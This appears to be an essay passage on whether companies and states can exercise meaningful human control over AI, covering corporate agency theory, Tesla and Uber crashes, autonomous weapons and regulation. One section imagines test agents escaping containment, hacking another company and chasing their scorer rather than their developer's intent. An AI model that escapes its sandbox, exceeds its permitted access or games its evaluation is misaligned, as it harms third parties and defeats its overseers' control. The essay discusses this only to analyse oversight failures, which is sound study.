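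Hess replies that most of a company's commitments grow out of what its members do over the years, in ways nobody planned, rather than coming from outside. New commitments have to fit the old ones, and even a new chief executive usually has to negotiate with the company she has joined. If an outsider forced a belief on a company against its existing commitments, Hess would compare this to brainwashing or hypnosis and wouldn't count the belief as the company's own. Hess can therefore accept the worry about history without accepting that it applies to every company.

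A stricter critic could require a company to be the ultimate originator of what it does, and Ish Haji has said that groups face an "uphill battle" to qualify. In *Do group agents have free will?*, List (2023) points out that Hess says little about whether a company could have acted otherwise, and he tries to fill that gap. He takes free will to require goals and beliefs, alternative possibilities, and actions caused by the agent's own intentions. He argues that group agents can meet all three requirements, as when a company faces two real options and its own intention explains which one it takes. A standard that excludes every company because others shaped it might also exclude people, since they don't choose their upbringing.

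The replies work better for some companies than for others. A manufacturer with 40 years of habits, quarrels and precedents has a point of view of its own in Hess's sense. A shell company registered last week to own a fleet of delivery robots has no such point of view if it has no staff and a single owner dictates every decision. It may be legally liable for the robots, but it can't be the agent that understands them, so anyone looking for a controller should look at the owner.

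### What organisational understanding would consist of

The conditions are easier to judge in a particular organisation, such as a hospital that uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. Suppose the hospital sees 400 patients a day and the system ranks two of them far too low, mostly older people whose heart attacks cause nausea instead of chest pain. The hospital has 60 nurses, so each nurse comes across such a patient about once a month and may well attribute it to bad luck. No nurse is in a position to see the pattern, even though none of them is careless.

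The hospital can see it only if *reporting lines* take the nurses' observations to someone who can compare one nurse's case with another's, and from there to the people who built the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have to avoid making that check unduly difficult. A supplier that gives the hospital only a number from 1 to 5 for each patient hasn't met the designers' duty. List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record what a system sensed and its internal state, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft.

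Somebody then has to look at the reports together. If nurses report half the cases, the hospital receives one report a day. A monthly *incident review* would have about 30 reports, but by then 60 patients would have waited too long. A weekly review could catch the problem after 14 patients, but it would have only seven reports, which might not be enough to reveal the pattern. So the hospital's understanding depends partly on how often a committee meets. It may be more useful to ask how many patients are affected before an organisation finds out about a problem than to ask whether it "knew".

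Reviewers who find a fault also need the authority to stop the system, or a quick route to someone who has it. If only the hospital's board can switch the system off, and it meets three weeks after the review finds the pattern, another 42 patients will be exposed to the same fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who wants a general to consider whether she "and/or her staff" could deactivate an autonomous weapon immediately. Mentioning staff is a small concession to the organisation, because it recognises that the people around her may be the ones able to stop the weapon.

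The hospital also has to meet the second half of tracing, and here the gap between the programmers and the commanders could reappear between its own departments. Its lawyers might know that families blame the hospital, and settle each complaint quietly. Its technicians might know that the system misjudges nausea, and treat this as an accuracy problem for the next version. The hospital would then have both kinds of understanding without putting them together. To satisfy the group-agent reading, the complaint and the technical fault have to reach the same decision-makers, who can treat the harm as something the hospital must answer for and prevent.

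The hospital could run a drill to test whether the structure works. It would feed a series of invented cases with the same fault through its reporting system and see whether anyone connects them, how long that takes, and whether those who do can restrict the AI system. If nothing happens, the policies that describe the reporting lines are of little use.

List would go further and require such structures. He proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they are fit to be held responsible. As with all licensing, an applicant can show an inspector an ethics committee whose advice it ignores, so regulators would have to check what happened when the committee objected to something profitable.

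### Does a named officer bring us back to one person?

The hospital could also name an officer who answers for the system. If she understands it, accepts responsibility for it and can stop it, she satisfies the single-person reading, and we no longer need to settle whether a hospital can understand anything. This fits the common view, found for example in Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), that AI behaviour must ultimately be traced back to human agents.

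She probably can't do it alone, though. She learns about the patients with nausea only because nurses report them and a committee compares the reports. Without the organisation around her, she would know as little as any single nurse. Her dependence on the hospital doesn't disqualify her, since tracing allows a person to be "in a position to understand" and a general also relies on what her staff tell her. Good organisation may be valuable in practice largely because it produces an individual who can satisfy the single-person reading when nobody could do so unaided.

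Her departure would make it clearer whether the hospital needs to understand the system itself. Suppose she resigns and her successor needs two months to learn the system properly. On the single-person reading, tracing fails during those two months unless someone else at the hospital or the supplier meets the condition. On the group-agent reading, tracing can continue as long as the nurses keep reporting, the committee keeps meeting and someone can still stop the system. If all of this ends when she leaves, the hospital had only employed someone who understood the system and had never understood it as a group.

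Appointing an officer can also make things worse. The hospital could appoint someone with an impressive title but no access to the reports and no power to interrupt anything, then present her to the families when something goes wrong. She would understand too little to satisfy the single-person reading, and her appointment wouldn't satisfy the other reading either, because it would do nothing to connect what the hospital knows with what it does. She would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she couldn't have prevented.

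The officer may therefore be a controller herself, or she may speak for a hospital that is one, as an ambassador speaks for a state. An ambassador needn't understand everything her government knows, but she has to be able to find out and to take complaints back to people who will deal with them. A hospital that wants to satisfy both readings should have an officer who can fill both roles, because a person who understands the system notices when the organisation has stopped paying attention.

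### If a company, why not the machine?

Defenders of corporate responsibility have mostly argued that a company can have the relevant capacities if something in it performs the same functions. A company without feelings or a humanlike mind can still have something that works like guilt, and can store information and act on it. An AI system could perhaps do the same by recording its mistakes, predicting who would complain about them, apologising and changing its behaviour. If a company can satisfy tracing without being human, it is hard to see why the AI system shouldn't also satisfy it and become its own controller.

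List largely accepts the parallel. He describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware instead of electronics. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet the conditions for responsibility, although when he wrote the paper he thought existing systems didn't. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they, or at least their legal representatives, were fit to be held responsible. He suggests that if a system couldn't be a responsible agent, its owners or operators could be strictly liable for the harm it did, even if they weren't at fault.

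List notes that humans make up a group agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and run. He also notes that if companies can discuss moral reasons only because their members can, an AI system would have no members to give it that ability. He answers that the ability could have a different basis in a machine.

Courtenage draws the same parallel to show that it fails. In his example, one man wants another to suffer and uses a third person to bring it about. If the schemer merely blocks every action that would spare the victim, and the third person freely decides to empty the victim's bank account, the third person is still responsible. But if the schemer secretly shapes the third person's beliefs and desires so that he can't conceive of doing anything except harm, the third person isn't responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this *covert nonconstraining control*,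 because the person does what he wants, but someone else has arranged what he wants.

Courtenage thinks every machine is in this second position, because its designers give it a goal and a way of choosing, and it can't judge whether they are any good. A company also has designers, but it consists of people whose beliefs and wishes the design didn't create. Directors who have come to care about pollution can rewrite the company's articles, even if the founders thought only about profit. The company's design therefore manipulates it only in part, and Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent.

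He considers several ways in which a machine might escape:

- *Its owners can revise it, as directors revise a company.* Courtenage replies that directors are part of the company, whereas the owners and users of a machine are not part of the machine.
- *It can choose at random.* Someone who decides by throwing dice has chosen to rely on the dice, but in a machine it was the designer who made that choice.
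- *It can rewrite its own code.* It would judge the changes by standards that came from its original design, so the manipulation would carry over.

Courtenage concedes more to a fourth suggestion, that a design might be too loose to count as manipulation. If engineers told a robot only to make people happy and left it to learn how, the robot might have enough freedom to be responsible. He doesn't say how much freedom is enough. This is a serious gap, because developers train many AI systems on examples instead of writing out their rules. It isn't obvious that such a system is more tightly bound than a junior employee who has learned to want whatever the company rewards.

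The claim that companies contain people and machines don't is also questionable, because the theory of meaningful human control often counts the people around a device as part of the system. On that view, an automated car system includes its driver, and a drone system includes its crew. If having persons as parts makes an agent responsible, Courtenage needs to explain why a company's staff count as part of the company but a machine's driver or crew don't count as part of the machine.

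Even so, the presence of people matters to tracing for a simpler reason than the one he gives, which is that tracing belongs to a theory of *human* control. An AI system that understood itself and accepted responsibility might close a responsibility gap, as List hopes, but no human would control the system by virtue of that. We might decide that human control was no longer necessary, but that is different from having it. A company can claim to exercise human control because humans do its understanding and deciding together and can change how they do it. This answer to the parity objection doesn't depend on whether machines can ever be responsible.

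It restricts the group-agent reading, because a company no longer qualifies just by functioning like an agent. Suppose the hospital replaces its review committee with a second AI system, which reads every report within a minute and adjusts the ranking system. The second system finds the patients with nausea after three cases instead of 14. Judged by function alone, the hospital now understands its ranking system better than before, although nobody who works there may know what the two systems are doing.

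Hakli and Mäkelä argue that humans and robots cannot together form a morally responsible collective agent. People can use an AI system to find a pattern, much as they use a microscope to find a bacterium, and still understand the result and decide what to do about it. But if the second system finds the fault, corrects it and closes the file before anyone can object, the hospital's staff play no part in the process that was supposed to count as the hospital's understanding. That is a problem whether or not Hakli and Mäkelä are right. For the hospital to be a controller, its staff don't each need to know everything about the system, but some of them must be able to follow what it is doing, recognise a harm as their responsibility, and stop it.

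## Was the company in control when its system caused harm?

We can say exactly what the nurses, technicians and lawyers in an invented hospital know. After a real accident, we have to work out what people knew from crash data, court papers and investigators' reports. People usually compile these records to find out who was at fault or what caused the accident, not who was in control. Fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance and an Uber test car are documented well enough for us to try to judge control. For each, we need to know whose reasons the system followed, who understood it, and who accepted responsibility for it.

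### Autopilot in 2016

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find a *control gap* in the 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver. He had stopped using the wheel and pedals to get to his destination safely, and the car couldn't always do that for him. A better car might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also describe how tracing can fail between a carmaker and its customers. The maker knows the car's limits but passes responsibility for them to the driver through its terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the car. This is the same split as between the weapon's programmers and its commanders, except that a sale now separates the two sides. Tesla's 2016 defence, that the car had performed within its limits and the driver hadn't monitored it properly, fits this pattern. Mecacci and Santoni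 de Sio had little evidence about what people at Tesla knew, but a later crash produced much more.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

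Most of the detail about the crash comes from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims a jury should hear. At that stage a judge has to read disputed evidence in favour of the side resisting dismissal, here the plaintiffs, so the order isn't a neutral account of it.

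The car followed McGee's most proximal reason. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but it sped up when he pressed the accelerator. It did not follow his more distal wish to avoid hitting anything. It detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and never braked. So far, this resembles the 2016 case.

Tesla's own reasons are harder to identify. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, only on highways and limited-access roads. But the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road, so its behavior didn't match the manual. The manual may not reflect what Tesla had decided the car should do, however. The software could already distinguish types of road, since it applied the 45 mph limit away from highways, and one of the plaintiffs' experts said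 Tesla had the technology to keep Autopilot off Card Sound Road altogether. If he was right, the car would have behaved differently had Tesla decided differently, so it tracked Tesla's actual decision.

Tesla doesn't really deny that the car did what the company wanted when it let McGee choose where to use Autopilot. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that it had designed Autopilot to leave drivers in ultimate control and have them "take ultimate responsibility for their driving". The plaintiffs also treated the lack of restrictions as deliberate, but said that Tesla's motive was to collect more data and make more money.

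### What did Tesla know about McGee?

McGee said he knew that the car couldn't drive itself and that he had to watch for stop signs, but he also thought it would stop for a parked car. He therefore accepted responsibility for a system without understanding the limitation that mattered. He had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas without their hands on the wheel, although he didn't think anything Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said influenced him to buy the car.

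Tesla had better information. After the 2016 crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla didn't reply to the recommendations.

Tesla's records also showed that McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

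On Hess's account, a company has discovered a problem when its people change how they deal with it because of what they notice. Tesla partly meets this standard, because someone there realised that drivers stop paying attention and built strikeouts into the car in response. But a driver could cancel a strikeout in a few seconds, and Tesla apparently treated the 23rd the same as the first, which a carmaker that learned from its records would not have done.

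The evidence about what Tesla understood has limits. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself, but the court order gives no date for the survey, so it doesn't show what Tesla knew in 2019. In another case, a Florida appeals court found in February 2025 that the evidence did not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver assistance was likely to kill or seriously injure people. Judge Bloom reached a different view partly because she had a fuller record. The single-person reading of tracing would require identifying which employees knew what, but neither court had to do that.

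### What the verdict does and doesn't establish

The jury had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. Judge Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car, because the two people McGee hit had not relied on anything Tesla said. So the company's advertising didn't count as a separate wrong against his victims, though it could still help explain why McGee trusted the car.

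In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, 2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. According to CarComplaints, a website for car owners, Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.57 million.

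The 33 per cent is Tesla's share of the fault, not a measure of its control, and a company can be liable for a defective design even if nobody there understood the defect. The punitive damages bear more directly on tracing because they depend on awareness. The law firm Hanson Bridgett explains that the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award them. Intentional misconduct requires actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and likely to injure someone, and gross negligence requires a conscious disregard for people's safety. The jury evidently thought that Tesla had known enough to act differently.

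Tesla replied that McGee was the only cause of the crash. It said that he had overridden its safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted. The experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. These are good reasons to doubt that a different design would have saved Benavides Leon, but they don't cast doubt on Tesla's control of the design.

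In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed, and *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs urged the appeals court in September to keep the verdict. A higher court could still reduce the damages or order a new trial, so the finding about Tesla's state of knowledge isn't final.

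### What drivers can tell us about the company

Researchers have also studied control in cars like these outside of accidents. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 99 people testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. The researchers searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task together with safety or trust. They judged the car in each passage to be tracking the driver's reasons if it had done what the driver wanted.

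In all 37 passages where people felt unsafe, the car had failed to track their reasons. It had also failed in 13 of the 54 passages where they felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they kept a foot near the pedal and could take over quickly. Others assumed the car knew better than they did, including one who was impressed when it moved into a lane that turned out to be faster. Feeling safe is weak evidence of being in control, and drivers who assume the car knows better may be in more danger than those who complain. The researchers recruited participants through social media, and the original interviewers hadn't designed their questions to measure meaningful human control.

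*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes a more direct test, in which 24 people overtook other vehicles in a driving simulator. The car helped them steer, but once in every automated trial it headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and they had to correct it. The more the driver and the car pulled the wheel in different directions, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. People felt less in control when the car resisted them, and they liked gentle guidance that matched what they were trying to do. The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university, so the researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as findings about drivers in general.

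Neither study can show whether a company controls its cars. When a driver complains that her Tesla brakes too late, Tesla may have set it to brake late for a smoother ride, or the software may be failing to do what Tesla intended. She would have the same experience either way. In the simulator, the researchers had programmed the car to steer towards the motorcyclist, so it was doing what they intended when the drivers felt that it had stopped responding to them.

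To learn whether the company controls its cars, researchers would have to vary the company's decisions and see whether the cars behaved differently. They would also need to know whether, and how quickly, drivers' reports reach people who can change the software. Tesla could run such a study on its own fleet. Outsiders mostly get this information when a court orders a company to hand it over.

### The test car in Tempe

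On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. Tempe police determined that the operator had been watching an episode of *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

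The system did not consistently classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it failed to predict her path. It detected a bicycle moving into the car's way only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to avoid her. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing.

Uber, the operator and the state of Arizona all had reason to want the car to stop, so this was not a case of one controller's reasons prevailing over another's. The car didn't respond to any of their reasons. Like the classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background, it may have handled people well only in the places where its designers expected them to be. Engineers who tested it only at marked crossings could have concluded that it responded to pedestrians in general.

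According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. So Uber's engineers could have made the car respond to people in the road if they had seen the problem, but the company's way of working did not lead them to see it before she died.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for how it assessed risks and supervised operators, and for having no measures against the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. It attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also found Arizona's oversight of testing insufficient, which raises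 the separate question of how a state could control such cars.

The unit that ran the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while Cruise, a competitor, used two. A second operator might have noticed that the first was looking at a screen. Removing the second operator made the remaining one's attention more important, and the company had no good way of checking it.

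On the single-person reading, it is doubtful that anyone satisfied the tracing criterion. The operator knew she was supposed to watch the road, but she had no obvious way to know that the designers had not accounted for people like Herzberg. The designers knew what they had built, but nothing suggests that any of them saw this omission as a danger they would have to answer for. On the group-agent reading, it is equally doubtful that Uber satisfied the criterion, because it had no safety division that could have combined its employees' knowledge.

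In 2019 one Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 another charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She could have prevented the death by doing her job, unlike an officer who has no information and no power. But her lapse was predictable, and Uber had organised the work so that one such lapse could kill someone. The prosecutors decided who had committed a crime that they could prove, and their decisions don't establish that Vasquez had been in control of the car or that Uber hadn't needed to be.

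### Agents that leave the test

Each of these cars had a person at the wheel, but AI agents can work in large numbers with nobody watching each one, which affects how the two criteria apply. Suppose an AI developer is testing how well 500 of its agents can carry out cyberattacks, and has tried to isolate them from one another and from the outside world. Over a weekend, many of them get out, exchange 20,000 messages and break into another company's systems.

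Suppose also that the agents are mainly trying to get a high mark from the software that scores the test. The developer built this scorer to measure what they can do, but their behaviour depends on the scorer itself and not on the developer's reason for building it. A different scorer might change what they do, but the developer's wish to keep them inside the test does not. This is a failure of tracking, and a stranger one than that of Uber's car, which didn't respond to a person in front of it, because these agents respond skilfully to something their developer never meant them to pursue.

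The developer learns what happened only when the other company announces the break-in, four days after it ended. So during the attack, nobody at the developer could recognise what the agents were doing and stop them.

The agents left a written trail, but it didn't put the developer in a position to understand what they were doing, because no one could have read it in time. At ten seconds per message, one person would need more than 55 hours to read all 20,000, which is longer than the weekend. The developer would have needed an automatic way to find the alarming messages, and people ready to act on them.

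When the developer later searches its records, it finds that a few agents had escaped from a smaller test the month before. If anyone had noticed at the time, the developer would have had a warning.

### Can a company accept responsibility too late?

Suppose the developer then publishes a frank account of the attack and suspends its tests for a month. Under Björnsson and Hess's standard for a company's counterpart of guilt, these actions count in its favour, though less so if it acts only because the public is watching. But they don't show that the developer satisfied the tracing criterion during the attack.

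Suppose the agents of two such developers cause the same harm. At the first developer, an engineer had warned before the test that the agents might get out. She knew that people would rightly blame her if they did, and she could stop the test at any time. At the second, nobody had considered the possibility. Afterwards, both publish the same frank report, with the same apology and promises. Only the first could have satisfied the tracing criterion before the harm, but nobody could tell this from the reports.

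Records from before and during the test would be better evidence of control than a company's later willingness to take the blame. A risk assessment might show that somebody expected agents to escape, and a log might show who was watching and whether they could shut everything down. Without these records, the company's willingness to take the blame shows only what it is like now. Tracing is supposed to ensure that someone can prevent the harm, and an apology comes too late for that, although it may help with the next test.

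Responsibility may still trace back to an earlier decision, as it does with the drunk driver. Someone chose to test agents with advanced hacking skills inside an enclosure that didn't hold. If the people who made that choice understood the risk, they may be responsible for the attack even though they couldn't control it once it began. If they didn't understand the risk, we have to ask whether they should have, especially since agents had already escaped from a smaller test.

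### Different failures, different remedies

The table compares the two real companies with the invented developer. For Tesla it covers the 2019 crash, where the evidence is best.

| | Tesla | Uber | AI developer (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose reasons did the system follow? | The driver's use of the accelerator, and Tesla's choice to let him decide where to use Autopilot | Nobody's, when it mattered | Nobody's; the agents pursued the scorer |
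| Who understood it? | Tesla had much of the information; the driver overestimated the car | Probably no one | No one in time |
| Who accepted responsibility? | The driver; Tesla denies liability | The operator pleaded guilty; Uber settled | The developer, afterwards |
| Tracking of the company's reasons | Largely met | Failed | Failed |
| Tracing within the company | Disputed | Failed | Failed during the attack |

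A company may fix one failure and leave the other in place. Uber's new software would have braked for Herzberg, but it would not have given the company a way to find the next omission. A safety division might have found the omission sooner, but the car would still have hit people until engineers changed the code. If Tesla had kept Autopilot off country roads, the system's use would have matched the manual more closely, but drivers on motorways could still have expected too much of their cars.

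Oddly, the worse the plaintiffs make Tesla's conduct look, the stronger the case that Tesla was in control. If they are right that Tesla knew people were misusing Autopilot, could have prevented it, and chose not to, then Tesla understood its system and the system did what Tesla wanted. Tesla would then come close to meeting both criteria, much like the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. If Tesla did not know that its design was dangerous, it looks less culpable, but also less like a controller.

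Having less control doesn't excuse Uber, because it could have prevented that. It chose to test an unfinished car on a public road with one operator and no formal safety plan. A developer that tests dangerous agents in an enclosure it hasn't properly checked is equally unable to use lack of control as an excuse.

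## Can a state control AI systems that companies build?

A state can be the *user* of an AI system, when its soldiers or officials operate it, or a *rule-maker* for systems that other people operate. Arizona was a rule-maker in the case of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg. It neither built nor drove the car, but it allowed Uber to test such cars on its roads. An army that launches a drone is a user, and is more directly involved. In both positions, the state often depends on companies that know far more about the system than anyone in government does.

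### A weapon and a targeting procedure

Autonomous weapons are a hard case for the idea that a state controls the AI systems it uses. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, argues that such a weapon can still be under human control, because people make the important decisions before they launch it. NATO's main political body, the North Atlantic Council, sets the goals of an operation and approves broad sets of targets. The commander needs its approval to add others. The commander and staff then work through six phases:

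1. They turn the commander's goals into tasks and desired effects.
2. They choose targets, check them against the law and the intelligence, and rank them.
3. They work out which weapons could achieve the effect without excessive harm to civilians.
4. The commander assigns weapons to targets and restricts their use where necessary.
5. A unit plans the attack in detail and carries it out.
6. They assess the results and adjust the goals and tasks for the next round.

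The fifth phase contains what Roorda calls the *central decision*, after which nobody can influence the direct effects of the attack. For a sniper, it is the decision to pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that people can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a machine that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires when it finds one, it comes at launch, perhaps hours before the shot.

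Whoever makes this decision has to know the situation, how it might change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon will behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If she isn't convinced that the effects will be lawful, she should cancel the attack or keep planning. Roorda thinks the weapon needn't be able to tell soldiers from civilians, because the law concerns the effects of an attack, not how the army achieves them.

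Suppose a weapon searches for enemy radars, and there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour that the enemy will move one next to a school. Over a nine-hour search, the risk is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. A commander who finds that unacceptable can shorten the search, which is one of the restrictions Roorda recommends. But she has to know how often the enemy moves its radars, and the procedure can't guarantee that she will.

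The procedure can make weapons track the reasons of people far from them. If the Council took power stations off its list, the staff would stop proposing them as targets. But the Council has to change its mind before the central decision, because a machine that nobody can recall continues to act on the old list, like the car that kept the old speed limit.

Roorda's argument is weaker for targets that nobody has identified in advance. When a target turns up during an operation, NATO's doctrine requires someone with authority to approve the attack. If a machine finds a tank and fires at it, nobody has given that approval. Roorda suggests that commanders limit such operations. That may be wise, but finding unexpected targets is one of the main reasons to want a weapon that searches for them.

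### Following the procedure without understanding the weapon

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept control at a distance, but they object to Roorda's assumption that current rules and practices are enough. Roorda lists what commanders have to know, but a commander can complete every phase correctly and still be wrong about how the weapon behaves.

Roorda could reply that a commander who doesn't understand a weapon should restrict its use or not use it at all. He expects that commanders may restrict sophisticated weapons more than simple ones, which are easier to understand. This protects civilians only if the commander realises what she doesn't know, and the commanders in the 2018 paper's example did not. Training would help more than another rule. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* likewise makes knowledge of the weapon the first basis of control, and lists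 poor training among the ways to lose control.

Procedures can also hide a lack of control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes how organisations turn a principle such as meaningful human control into audit trails and checklists, which may "merely demonstrate control on paper". A signed form shows that an officer authorised a launch, but not that she could have predicted what the weapon would do.

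Some legal scholars think that a sound decision at launch isn't always enough, even from a commander who understands the weapon. They give humans three roles:

- to stop a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians;
- to remain criminally responsible if an attack breaks the law;
- to ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, decides whether a person lives or dies.

A commander who can't recall the weapon can't fill the first role after launch. How much this matters depends on the weapon. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may need only a supervisor who can abort, since a missile has no passengers and there is little time to act. A weapon that hunts for vehicles in a city would need a human to approve each target. These scholars would require the stricter control by default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. A state that followed this advice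 would still have to train its commanders, but they would have more chances to correct a mistake.

### Why legal attribution isn't control

If an army's weapon hits a bus full of civilians, international law connects the state with the strike more simply, through what lawyers call *attribution*. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

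A strike can be legally attributed to a state even if the weapon didn't respond to anyone's reasons. Suppose a government forbids its army to use a certain weapon near towns. An officer uses it there anyway, and the weapon misidentifies a bus as an army lorry and hits it. The strike is still legally attributed to the state, even though the officer ignored the government's reasons and the weapon failed to respond to the officer's.

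A state can also have a lot of influence over a group without being legally responsible for what the group does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court did not attribute the rebels' violations to the United States, because the evidence didn't show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. A government could similarly pay for a contractor's AI system and shape its design without being legally responsible for everything the contractor does with it.

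These rules make sense because they help to establish which state has to make amends when its conduct has broken an international obligation. The families of the people on the bus shouldn't have to prove what a general understood. Criminal courts do examine what individuals knew and intended, and they may convict nobody for the same strike. A state can therefore owe compensation for a strike by a weapon that was never under its meaningful control.

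### Rules that states haven't agreed

The general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, blinding lasers and other weapons, met in Geneva to decide what to do next. A group of government experts had drawn up "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

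The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block what the others want.

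The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would address the weakest point in Roorda's argument, since no commander can make an informed central decision about a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict. It would also require states to find out how predictable their weapons are before using them.

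### When the state only makes the rules

A state that regulates AI systems built by companies can't rely on its own chain of command to control them. We can use the speed-limit test to find out whether it does control them. In this test, we change the state's reasons, hold the company's own wishes fixed, and see whether the systems behave differently.

The European Union exercises powers that its member states have given it, though it is not itself a state. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a company reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. If a company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

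Suppose the Commission decides that a model gives too much help to people planning cyberattacks, and the company disagrees. If the company changes the model because the Commission requires it, the model tracks the Commission's reason through the company. If the company would have made the same change anyway, we can't tell from the change who is in control.

Suppose a government persuades companies to sign a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits instead of passing a binding law. At first, the companies might behave exactly as they would under the law. But when the government wants something the companies don't, it can appeal to their reputations or threaten to legislate. Otherwise, their AI systems will follow the government's reasons only as far as the companies agree with them. The companies' good behaviour therefore doesn't show that the government has any influence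 over them.

Legal powers can also fail the test. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion would lose €200 million by restricting its model. The maximum fine is €300 million, but if the company sees a 50% chance of avoiding it, the expected cost is €150 million, and a company that considered only money would not restrict the model. The Commission's power to withdraw a model may matter more than its power to fine, but it still has to find the problem first.

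The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead assigns legal responsibility for driving to a company. Each authorised self-driving car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. The Act also requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said that it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so the full scheme is still untested.

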